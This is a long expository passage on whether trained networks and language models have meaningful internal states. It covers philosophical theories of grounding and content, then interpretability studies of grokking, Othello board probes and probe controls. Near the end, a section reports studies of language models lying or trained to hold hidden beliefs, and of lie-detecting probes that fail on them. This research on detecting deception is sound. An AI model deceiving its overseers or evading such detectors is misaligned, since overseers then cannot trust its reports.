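For each sentence, the score measured how much the network's output raised the probability of the event described, as a share of the largest possible rise. If "Charlie beats Heidi" raises the probability that Charlie wins from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A network might get this score by learning only that somebody wins, so the researchers also scored competing events, such as Heidi winning. If her probability falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the score is −0.15/0.2 = −0.75, since a fall is measured as a share of the largest possible fall. The network's advantage is the first score minus the second, or 1.25. If it had learned only that somebody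 wins, both scores would rise equally and the advantage would be zero.

The final study tested 140 networks of seven designs on about 350 sentences. Designs of similar size did about equally well on the easy tests. On the basic-event test, two kinds of recurrent network, which read a sentence word by word, did significantly better than transformers. Both have gates that control what the network keeps in memory, and a recurrent network without gates didn't have this advantage. Most designs improved on this test when the targets also included information about the individual people and things. Sentences with more modifiers were harder.

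Supplying meanings therefore didn't ensure that every network learned to combine them equally well. Each design in the earlier stage had only about 66,000 parameters, so the ranking may not hold for large transformers. The experiment also doesn't answer Searle or Harnad, because the targets are just more numbers, and they are about Charlie only because the researchers interpret them that way.

### Images, programs and the results of actions

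Companies now rarely train their systems on text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "large language model" broadly enough to include models that process images, code and commands for other software. It defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to change their behavior.

Training on more than text supplies much of what Bender and Koller said was missing. A model that runs its own code and sees the results receives the inputs and outputs that were absent from their Java example. Captioned photographs connect words with things people can see. These data help more with some words than with others. A photograph of a coconut shows its shape but not its weight, while an agent that deletes a file and finds it gone has acted on the thing that "file" refers to.

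Harnad's argument is also weaker when a network learns to recognise objects from a camera, though its recognition can still differ from a person's. Floridi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models that handled images were sensitive to some features of pictures but differed from people on what one can do with an object.

Adding sensors does not affect Searle's argument. When critics suggested putting the program in a robot, he replied that the person in the room would just receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera. Floridi and colleagues also count image files and the outputs of software tools as more content for the model to process. They hold that people experience the world, while machines only process representations of it. But eyes also turn light into signals, so Floridi and colleagues need to explain why nerve signals can ground a word and camera signals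 can't. If the explanation is that people have conscious experiences, the dispute is no longer about training data. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether a rich enough connection through sensors and movement could count as grounding.

Their account also relies on a person to interpret every output. An agent's command to delete a file works even if nobody reads it, so a human reader is no longer the only link between the output and the world. This doesn't prove that the command means anything to the agent.

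Sceptics who rely on the lack of grounded data must defend the premise that text can't contain enough information about what lies outside language, and even then their conclusion applies to few current systems. To extend it to systems with cameras and tools, they must defend a stronger premise, either that no program can understand more than a person following its instructions or that only experience can ground a symbol.

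Their opponents also have premises to defend. Piantadosi and Hill must defend the claim that relations between internal states count as meaning even when those relations fit more than one subject. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument depends most on the premise that a model can inherit a word's reference without the intention Kripke required of speakers. Søgaard must show that the structure a model shares with the world represents the world and isn't just something researchers can match to it.

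## Can training itself give a network's states their meaning?

In 1742, Anders Celsius proposed a temperature scale with 0 at the boiling point of water and 100 at its freezing point. Others soon reversed it, so a thermometer marked his way reads 20 where a modern one reads 80, though the mercury behaves the same in both. The number's meaning depends on convention, and philosophers call this kind of meaning derived.

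Training makes a classifier's output "cat" correct more often without changing what it means, much as adjusting a thermometer in melting ice makes its readings more accurate without changing what "20" means.

Not all meaning can be derived, because the people who interpret the thermometer must have thoughts that are about temperature without anyone interpreting them. John Searle holds that this original meaning differs in kind from derived meaning. Daniel Dennett doubts this. In a 1987 essay, he describes a drinks machine that enters a certain state whenever it accepts an American quarter. It also accepts the Panamanian quarter-balboa, which has the same size and weight, and in New York accepting one is a mistake. If someone ships the machine to Panama because it accepts quarter-balboas, the same state now registers quarter-balboas, and accepting an American quarter is the mistake. Dennett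 thinks natural selection gave our own states their content in a similar way.

If he is right, what a state is about can depend on why it is there. Training is part of why a network's states are there, so it might give them content that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets them. Several philosophers have developed theories of this kind, but they disagree about which parts of a state's history determine its content.

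### Recruited for what it indicates

Fred Dretske built his theory in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) around learning. He started from indication, which is stricter than reliable evidence. A state indicates something if, in the local conditions, the state never occurs without it. Smoke can indicate fire in this sense, but it can't indicate fire falsely, because smoke from a stage machine isn't a sign of fire. A representation has to be capable of error, and Dretske explained how a state could acquire that capacity. In one of his examples, a bird eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits.

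1. The sight of the butterfly puts the bird's brain into a state that, where the bird lives, indicates monarchs.
2. Because the state indicates monarchs, learning connects it to a movement, in this case avoidance.
3. The state now has the function of indicating monarchs. If a harmless viceroy butterfly with similar wings sets it off, the state misrepresents the viceroy as a monarch.

Gradient descent makes connections of this kind too. Let h be the activation of one unit inside a cat classifier, v the weight that connects it to the score for "cat", q the probability the network gives to "cat", and y the label, which is 1 for "cat" and 0 for anything else. The derivative of the loss with respect to v is (q − y)h. Suppose that h = 1, q = 0.9, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the derivative. Then v rises by 0.01 if an annotator labelled the picture "cat" and falls by 0.09 if the label is "not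 a cat". Over many pictures, training strengthens the connection if the unit tends to be active when the label is "cat".

The animal can affect v only through the picture, which determines h and q, and through the annotator, who supplies y.

### Three things the unit could be about

Suppose that every cat in the training pictures has a furry texture that appears in no other picture, and that the annotators labelled every picture correctly. After training, the unit is active on all the cat pictures and no others. It could then be about cats, about the texture, or about whatever annotators call a cat. All three fit the training history equally well, although new pictures could separate them:

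| New picture | Is there a cat? | Is the texture there? | Would annotators say "cat"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairless cat | yes | no | yes |
| Fake-fur cushion | no | yes | no |
| Very lifelike toy cat | no | yes | yes |
| Cat curled up like a fur hat | yes | yes | no |

An experimenter can show the network these pictures and see when the unit is active. If it is active on the cushion, it responds to the texture. But we can't tell from this whether the unit has correctly registered a texture or wrongly registered a cat. This is the same problem Kripke raised about "plus" and "quus".

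Philosophers know this as the frog problem. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues reported that certain fibres in a frog's optic nerve respond strongly to small, dark moving objects, and suggested that the frog uses them to detect bugs. A frog will also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it. Its signal is wrong about the pellet if it means "fly", but if it means "small dark moving thing", the signal is right and the frog was just unlucky. Where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were usually flies. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle which description is correct, because a frog eats the same number of flies under either.

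The texture in the classifier's case corresponds to the small dark thing in the frog's, and the cat corresponds to the fly. The annotators have no exact counterpart. Frogs survived because they swallowed food, and nobody had to judge that it was food, but a classifier's weights change according to whether its output matches someone's judgement.

### The standard solutions, tried on the unit

In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander argues that what a sensory signal means depends on what the system has the function of responding to, where responding is a causal matter. Being small, dark and in motion affects a frog's retina, but being nutritious doesn't. The signal therefore means roughly "small dark moving thing", and the frog doesn't misperceive the pellet. By the same reasoning, the cat unit represents the texture, since an annotator's opinion has no effect on what the camera records.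 This matches what an engineer would find by testing which features activate the unit. It also implies that the unit doesn't misrepresent the cushion. The error occurs later, when the network outputs "cat" or a person reading the output takes the texture for a cat.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at whatever uses the signal. *Biosemantics* (1989) gives the example of a beaver whose tail slap on the water sends other beavers diving for cover. Many slaps are false alarms, but diving has helped beavers survive only when there was danger, so the slap means danger. The systems that use the frog's signal move its tongue and digest what it catches, and they perform their evolved function only if the frog catches food. On Millikan's theory, the signal therefore means that there is food, and signaling in response to the pellet is an error.

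What the cat unit represents depends on who or what uses it. The next layers of the network use its activation, and in training they succeeded when the output matched the label, so for them the unit's content is "something annotators would call a cat". But if the user is a person searching a photo collection for cats, success requires a cat. Millikan's theory allows both answers, since she also thinks that artefacts get functions from their makers' purposes. But if the unit is about cats because of its makers' purpose, its meaning is close to derived meaning.

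Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) explains the content of internal states using task functions and exploitable relations. A task function is an outcome that a system reliably produces across a range of inputs and conditions, and that evolution, learning or survival has stabilised. An exploitable relation is a relation between an internal state and the world that can help produce that outcome. For example, the state may correlate with a condition in the world, or its structure may match the world's, as a map's does. The state's content is the condition whose correlation with it explains the system's success without relying on a correlation with something else.

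In the classifier, the outcome that training stabilised is a match with the label. The unit's correlation with the texture helps only because the texture correlates with the label, and its correlation with cats helps only because annotators label cats "cat". Its correlation with the annotators' judgements explains the match directly, so Shea's test seems to favour the third candidate, that the unit is about those judgements. The network needs no concept of a judgement for this to be true, just as a frog needs no concept of nutrition for its signal to be about food. The answer would change if the developers had released several versions of the network and kept this one because customers found their cats with it, since finding cats would then be part of what had stabilised it.

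Dretske offered his own solution in his 1986 essay *Misrepresentation*. An animal that learns can pick up new signs of the same thing, so a bird might come to recognise monarchs by their flight as well as their wings. The signs change over the bird's life, but they are all signs of monarchs, so on Dretske's account the bird's state is about monarchs. If further training made the cat unit respond to ears, whiskers and hairless cats, this argument would rule out the texture as what the unit represents. It would not rule out whatever the annotators label as a cat, because their labels determine which new signs the unit picks up. The argument also does not help with a network whose parameters no longer change, because one could in principle list everything the unit responds to.

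Fodor also objected that before Dretske can count a response after the learning period as an error, he must ask what would have happened if the same case had come up during learning. For the classifier, v would have followed the annotators' label, whether or not the picture showed a cat. If the lifelike toy had been among the training pictures, annotators would have called it a cat and v would have risen, whereas v would have fallen for the cat that looks like a hat.

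Developers could weaken that candidate by changing where the labels come from. For example, a veterinary clinic could pair its photographs with the results of a genetic test for species. Opinions about how an animal looks would then not affect the weights, and the case for "cat" would be much stronger. But the test also makes errors, so "whatever the test classes as a cat" becomes another candidate. In supervised training, the feedback always depends on some record of the thing, whereas a frog that swallows a pellet goes hungry regardless of any record.

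On these accounts, the content of a state depends on its history. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of him by chance. A random number generator could in principle produce exactly the parameters of the trained classifier. The two networks would give the same output for every picture, but at first only the trained one would have states with content. Millikan accepts that a person formed by chance would also lack such states at first, just as she accepts that a heart formed by chance would not yet have the function of pumping blood. Critics take this as a sign that content must depend on how a system works now. Deliberately copying the parameters is different, because people make the copy for what the original does.

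### The vector grounding problem

A language model without cameras never receives light from Paris, so it is harder to see how any of its states could acquire the function of carrying information about the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can nevertheless give such states content. A vector is a list of numbers, and their problem is how a model's vectors could refer to things without depending on people's interpretations. They separate five things that researchers call grounding, which a state for "dog" could have in these ways:

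- Referential grounding connects it to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the work speakers do to make sure that they mean the same thing by "dog".
- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored information about dogs, as in a database.

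They hold that only the first kind, referential grounding, solves the problem. Harnad proposed sensorimotor grounding, but this links one representation to another and doesn't explain how the image of a dog comes to be about dogs. An early version of the paper illustrates this with an imaginary brain implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have ample sensorimotor grounding, but its task would still be to continue a recording, just as a language model continues a text. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

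The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a state to refer to something. The state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying information about it. On the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people wrote the training text and that the world affected what they wrote. The network's link to the world is indirect, as is our link to quarks, which we know about from instruments and books.

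Their main argument for the second condition concerns fine-tuning on human preferences. If the feedback rewards factual accuracy, training favours internal states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. The model doesn't have to be accurate every time, because a state whose function is to track a fact can fail to do so. On their theory, such a failure is misrepresentation.

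Which answer training rewards depends on the feedback. In 2022, a new antenna raised the Eiffel Tower from 324 to 330 metres. Training on older text rewards "324". A rater who looks up the height rewards "330", but one who relies on memory may still reward "324". The third candidate from the classifier example therefore applies here too, as "what raters accept about Paris". Defenders can reply that raters are usually right and that the facts explain what they accept. But cats also explain why annotators say "cat". The two explanations should therefore be traced equally far, either to the city and the cat or only to the raters and the annotators.

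Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in some domains, because there are far more possible descriptions of the world than states of it. Suppose that a network has to complete sentences about the distance between any two of 1,000 French cities. It could store all 499,500 distances, or it could treat the region as flat, store two coordinates for each city (2,000 numbers in total) and calculate the distances from those. Training that favours economical solutions would favour the coordinates, and the network would then have states that vary with the cities' locations. Coelho Mollo and Millière's own example is a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello and has internal states that track the board. Such cases are most convincing when the domain has a strict structure. However, as with descriptions of left and right, a mirror image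 of the map would fit the distances equally well. The history that produced the distances must therefore be what makes it a map of France, which is why the theory needs both conditions.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that it is, only that states can be about things, which they regard as a possible step towards understanding. A reader raised a harder problem in the comments on their Brains Blog post about their paper. The internal states of an ordinary industrial controller also guide successful behaviour, and people judge its success too, so a controller seems to meet the same standard as a language model. Defenders could accept this and grant a little content to some very simple devices, as Millikan does for bacteria, but a sceptic would take that to show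 that the standard is too low.

The post also describes cases that rely less on anyone's opinion. Some newer models learn to control robots from images, instructions and records of movement, and training can favour states that help them choose actions with the right effects. If a robot has to lift a mug, success depends on where the mug ends up. The post adds that a network's contents may not match human concepts at all. The cat unit might be about some property we have no word for, in which case all three candidates would be wrong.

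### Reflecting meaning without representing it

Lisa Miracchi Titus doubts that training on text gives a model's states this kind of function. In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (2024), she proposes that a system has semantic understanding only if what its states mean helps to explain why it works and behaves as it does. She calls this condition the Functioning Criterion. She allows that activations and other formal properties may be the only causes of the system's behaviour, but she argues that we should credit a model with sensitivity to meaning only if the meanings of its states explain its behaviour better than other properties do.

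Titus thinks the output of language models is better explained by the statistics of where words occur. "The policeman found the suspect" and "The man found the suspect" are both ordinary sentences, so a model that learns to predict nearby words will treat "policeman" and "man" as similar. It has learned that they occur in similar positions. Because people use words meaningfully, a word's position correlates with its meaning, and the model's output looks meaningful. Titus concludes that such models "just reflect the semantic information that exists in the aggregate" in people's use of words. She thinks that ChatGPT's fine-tuning had not plausibly changed this, and that systems such as DALL-E, which link pictures with captions, face the same objection.

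Titus emphasises that training optimises these models for prediction, but the goal of a process doesn't determine how its products work. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet a frog's visual signals are not about reproduction. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly reply that sensitivity to patterns in text can be a way to track the world. In the example of the cities, suppose an experimenter changed the stored coordinates of Paris and all 999 predicted distances from Paris shifted to match. We could explain this much better by saying that the network has a map than by listing which words go together.

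Titus accepts that experiments on a network's internal workings are the right way to challenge her. She examines one study of BERT that tested whether the network's internal steps match those of a proposed procedure, and finds that it doesn't provide strong evidence of sensitivity to meaning. Her criterion therefore makes part of the dispute empirical. A positive result would still leave the frog problem open, because someone would have to show that the states track Paris and not just a consistent body of writing about Paris.

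### Auditing a claim of grounding

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, a revision of a preprint from December 2025, offer a way to check such claims without first choosing a theory of meaning. The auditor declares what each symbol should mean, which tasks count and how much error is acceptable. The audit then asks:

- whether the mechanisms belong to the system, and whether it acquired them through its own learning
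- whether single symbols and combinations have the declared meanings
- whether a given mechanism contributes to success now, and whether training kept it for that reason
- how much the meanings shift when someone disturbs the input or the internal states
- whether the system combines meanings by the declared rule, including in combinations it has not met

In one demonstration, a small network learned to move to points on a plane in response to commands such as RED WEST, which means the point one unit west of the red landmark. Two colours and four directions give eight commands, and the network trained on six of them. It then succeeded on every command except RED WEST, one of the two new ones, where it ended 0.58 units from the target, outside the limit of 0.5. Adding its own interpretations of RED and WEST would have brought it within the limit. So it met the declared standard for understanding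 the parts but didn't add them together as the rule required.

When Quigley and Maynard switched off the part of the processing that takes in the direction, all seven successes disappeared, so the mechanism contributes to success now. They still record its history as "uncertified" because this test doesn't show why training kept it. A mechanism might survive because it helps with something else, or because nothing removed it.

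For example, switching off the cat unit would make the network worse at finding cats, finding the texture and matching annotators. An experimenter could learn more by retraining the network with the toy cats and fur hats included, changing the labels, and seeing in which conditions the unit still develops. Quigley and Maynard recommend such experiments, but only with a stated account of how training retains mechanisms.

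Gradient descent differs from natural selection in a way that complicates the claim that training gives a network's states their meaning. Natural selection works on variants that actually exist, some of which leave more descendants than others, whereas gradient descent calculates which small change to a single network would reduce the loss. Quigley and Maynard regard it as an open question whether this counts as selection. The answer matters more for theories that define functions by selection among variants than for Dretske's, which requires only that learning connect a state to an output because of what the state indicates. Reinforcement learning is closer to the biological case, since a model can produce several answers and training makes the better-rated ones more likely, but the variants are answers, not internal states.

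The audit provides no general verdict on language models. Quigley and Maynard treat the argument from fine-tuning as a hypothesis about particular mechanisms, which requires evidence that feedback about the world helped to retain those mechanisms. They also distinguish the auditor's standard from how the system itself works, just as choosing a scale doesn't change what a thermometer measures. A model could therefore meet every declared standard for "Paris" while philosophers still disagreed about whether its states refer to the city.

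The table applies each account to the cat unit and to a language model's word "Paris", together with the internal state that produces it. Dretske, Millikan, Neander and Shea did not discuss these two cases, so their rows show what their principles imply.

| Account | Facts about training that count | The cat unit | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived meaning | None | Nothing, unless people agree on a reading | The city, because readers take it that way |
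| Dretske | What the state indicated when learning connected it to an output | Cats or annotators' judgements, if it can keep learning new signs; otherwise unsettled | Unsettled between the city and what people write about it |
| Neander | What the state acquired the function of responding to | The texture | Probably patterns in text, since only text reaches the model |
| Millikan | What had to be true for the state's users to succeed | Annotators' judgements if later layers are the users; cats if people are | What writers put next, after pretraining; the city, if later success depended on facts about it |
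| Shea | Which correlation directly explains the outcome that training stabilised | Annotators' judgements; cats, if success at finding cats stabilised it | What writers or raters say; the city, if facts decided the feedback |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Indirect links to the world, and selection for carrying information about it | Possibly cats, possibly something without a human name | Can refer to the city, most clearly after fine-tuning for accuracy |
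| Titus | Whether training produced a system whose workings meanings help to explain | No sensitivity to meaning, if statistics explain its working better | Reflects what people mean by the word without functioning to represent it |
| Quigley and Maynard | Where the mechanism came from and why training kept it | No verdict without evidence of why training kept it | No verdict without the same evidence |

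## What have researchers found inside trained networks?

Most theories of content make it depend partly on how a network uses its internal states, which a record of inputs and outputs doesn't show. One example is addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, where 100 + 20 = 7 because the count returns to 0 after 112. A network could store the answers for all 12,769 (113 × 113) pairs of numbers in a table, or it could calculate them. As with the three programs for squaring a number, its outputs wouldn't show which. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining a network's parameters and its activations, the numbers its units produce for a particular input.

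### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small, single-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums in this clock addition, or about 3,800. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input marked 7 as the neighbour of 8. It soon answered every training sum correctly but did badly on the others, as a lookup table would. The researchers kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported such delayed jumps in 2022 and named them grokking.

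By then the network no longer worked like a table. It placed each number on a circle and added by rotation. On a clock with only five hours, where one step is 72 degrees, the method works out 3 + 4 like this:

1. The number 3 becomes an angle of 216 degrees and 4 becomes 288. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are −0.81 and −0.59 for 216 degrees, and 0.31 and −0.95 for 288.
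2. Two rules from trigonometry combine them. The cosine of the total is (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, and the sine is (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.59. These belong to an angle of 144 degrees, where a clock hand would end up after turning 216 degrees and then another 288.
3. For each possible answer, the network turns back by that many steps and takes the cosine of the angle that remains. The scores are −0.81 for 0, 0.31 for 1, 1 for 2, 0.31 for 3 and −0.81 for 4.
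4. The highest score belongs to 2, which is the right answer, since 7 − 5 = 2.

One step on the clock with 113 hours is only about 3.2 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.998, so an answer that is off by one would score almost as well as the right answer. The network avoided this by using five circles at once, on which one step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, while an answer that is one too high scores between −0.97 and 0.71. If the five circles counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and the wrong one about −2.

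A network might only appear to use this method, so Nanda and colleagues also edited its output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%. They also replaced the scores with a formula made only of the five cosines, which did better on the test sums than the original network.

The same analysis explained the jump in test accuracy. The network memorised the training sums during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, its loss on both training and test sums barely changed. But the later in this period the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network, the higher its loss on the training sums, which showed that it was coming to rely on rotation even for sums it had already memorised. Test accuracy rose sharply only after this, when training cleared away the memorised answers. Nanda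 and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a pressure during training that shrinks all the parameters, because rotation works with smaller parameters than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, their networks never grokked.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, Varma and colleagues developed a general account of how a mechanism that memorises competes with a more efficient one that generalises. They used it to predict correctly that a network could lose the general method after learning it, and that some networks would learn it only partly.

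In this case we know almost completely how a trained network gets its answers, and it doesn't average between stored examples. But finding this out took a lot of manual work on one tiny network with an exact task, and researchers have nothing comparable for a whole language model.

### Recovering a board from a list of moves

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Someone who has only a list of moves must therefore track every change to know which discs are black.

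In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves. They generated 20 million games of random legal moves, and the network learned to predict each move from the ones before it. They didn't give it the rules or any information that the squares form a grid. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers trained another network on data that excluded every game opening on one particular square, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That network's error rate in tests was still only 0.02%.

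They then trained probes to read the state of each square (empty, black or white) from the network's activations. The table shows the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum) | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| With a hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

A probe with a hidden layer could recover the state of the board almost perfectly, but only from the trained network. The comparison with the untrained network matters because even random parameters preserve some information about the moves.

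A probe can read a property from a network's internal state even if the network doesn't use that property. Suppose a network has two hidden units, one that copies its first input and one that copies its second, and its output is 1 times the first unit plus 0 times the second. A probe can read the second input perfectly, but the output doesn't depend on it. To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher has to change the internal state and see whether the output changes in the right way.

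Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until their probe's output indicated that one disc had changed, then let the network continue. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black may play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the white disc becomes black, the move is illegal unless it traps something in another direction. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes across 1,000 tests, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 mistakes. In another 1,000 tests, which used altered boards that legal play can never reach, the average was 0.06 instead of 2.59. Since no game in the training data contained these boards, memory of past games can't explain the result.

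Li and colleagues concluded from the failure of their linear probes that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined their network and found that a linear probe works if it is trained to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent, rather than black discs from white. A disc is black if it belongs to the mover and Black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is to move, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives its colour. The network's representation was simple, but in categories the first researchers hadn't tried. This is the same problem as Goodman's "green" and "grue", and it means that a failed probe is weak evidence that a property is absent.

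The network's model of the board may not be unified either. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found it to be fragmented.

### When the probe does the work

A probe can also succeed because it has learned the task itself. It is trained on labelled examples, so a large enough probe may memorise answers that the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every distinct word a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict that tag. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined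 a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identified parts of speech equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost anything about a word, so its success reveals little about ELMo. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have seemed better only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

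The method assumes that success on the random tags comes from the probe alone, but a network's activations also help if they make each word easy to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption after testing a probe that appeared the least selective by this measure but the most selective by another.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to whatever a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when transplanted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels.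 All 50 real probes in the main analysis outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for another.

A good score on a control task shows that the information was in the activations in an accessible form. Showing that the network uses the information still requires an intervention, like the one on the Othello board.

### Looking for beliefs

The most valuable thing to read from a language model would be whether it represents a statement as true. The probes for the "quirky" models that answered differently for Alice and Bob attempted this, as had earlier work. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier methods and found that both failed in very basic ways.

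Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on statements that people had labelled true or false. On a set of common facts, it was right more than 80% of the time, but none of the statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, roughly the same as guessing, even when they also trained the probe on other negated sentences. A probe that detected truth should have reversed its answer when "not" was inserted, so this one had detected something else.

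The other method, by Burns and colleagues, needed no labels. It looked for a way of reading the network's activations that gave a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, as a consistent believer would. But other properties besides truth also fit this pattern. For example, if most people in the West have an opinion on a matter, they believe either the statement or its negation, so "most Westerners believe this" passes the same test.

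Adding negations to a probe's training data is easy, but other alternative explanations of what the probe detects are harder to rule out. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and these also tend to be statements that scientists accept and anyone can look up. A probe trained on them could detect whether a statement is true, whether scientists accept it, or whether it can be looked up, just as a network trained on annotators' labels could learn what annotators say.

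In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what it would take to call an internal state a belief. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on subjects the model should know about, what the probe reads is mostly true.
- Coherence: the readings roughly obey logic and probability, and rephrasing doesn't change them. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" reads as true, so should "the dog is to the left of the cup".
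- Uniformity: the same way of reading works for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state to decide what to write.

They illustrate use with a model that advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain. If researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was relying on that state. Use is harder to judge in real cases than for a disc in Othello, because a model can use a true belief either to lie or to answer honestly, and we often don't know which output to expect. There is also some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that even among statements about cities, true and false ones differed along one direction in the activations when the statements were positive and along another when they were negated.

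Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that their standards for attributing beliefs to a model are partly practical. If a model tracked truth in a piecemeal way that no single probe could follow, they would see little use in talking about its beliefs. They also set aside the question of whether a model's words refer to anything.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that interpretability should recover a system's attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Researchers would then need to find both a state that represents "it is hot outside" and the model's attitude to that proposition, because a model can also suppose it, deny it or write a story in which it is true.

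Existing probes can fail on stories. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight lie-detecting probes on the 8,916 responses. Many failed, particularly at distinguishing true from false answers given by the same character.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on models that lied because a prompt gave them a motive, and all four worked better on more capable models. He then tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which he had verified by reading the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning was right 82% of the time, with truths and lies weighted equally, partly because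 Cooney had selected beliefs that appeared in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Good predictions from a bad map

A network can predict well without having a good internal model of whatever produced its data, despite what the Othello result might suggest. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a hypothetical game in which two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows. Any column is a legal choice until it is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it contains no information about the board.

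Researchers looked at longer continuations instead of checking one move at a time. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same position should allow the same continuations. If they lead to different positions, some continuation should be allowed after one but not the other, though the difference may appear only many moves later.

They applied these new tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for journeys between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The models were excellent by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were possible, they usually found the shortest route, and probes could apparently read the current location from their activations. But the models did poorly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by a model's routes, it contained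 streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning also broke down when they were forced to take detours.

The strange map depends partly on how the researchers drew it, and their tests need a threshold for how probable a turn must be to count as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticizes the tests' sensitivity to this threshold and proposes a test without one, using sequences chosen to make the model fail. But neither point explains why the model has trouble with detours, when a driver with a decent map can recover from a wrong turn.

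In the 2025 study where a network predicted orbits without recovering Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues used a method they call an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read the network's activations. They trained the network further on small artificial datasets that obeyed a proposed law, then looked at how it filled in the cases the data left open. A network organised around Newton's law should fill them in as the law requires, but theirs didn't.

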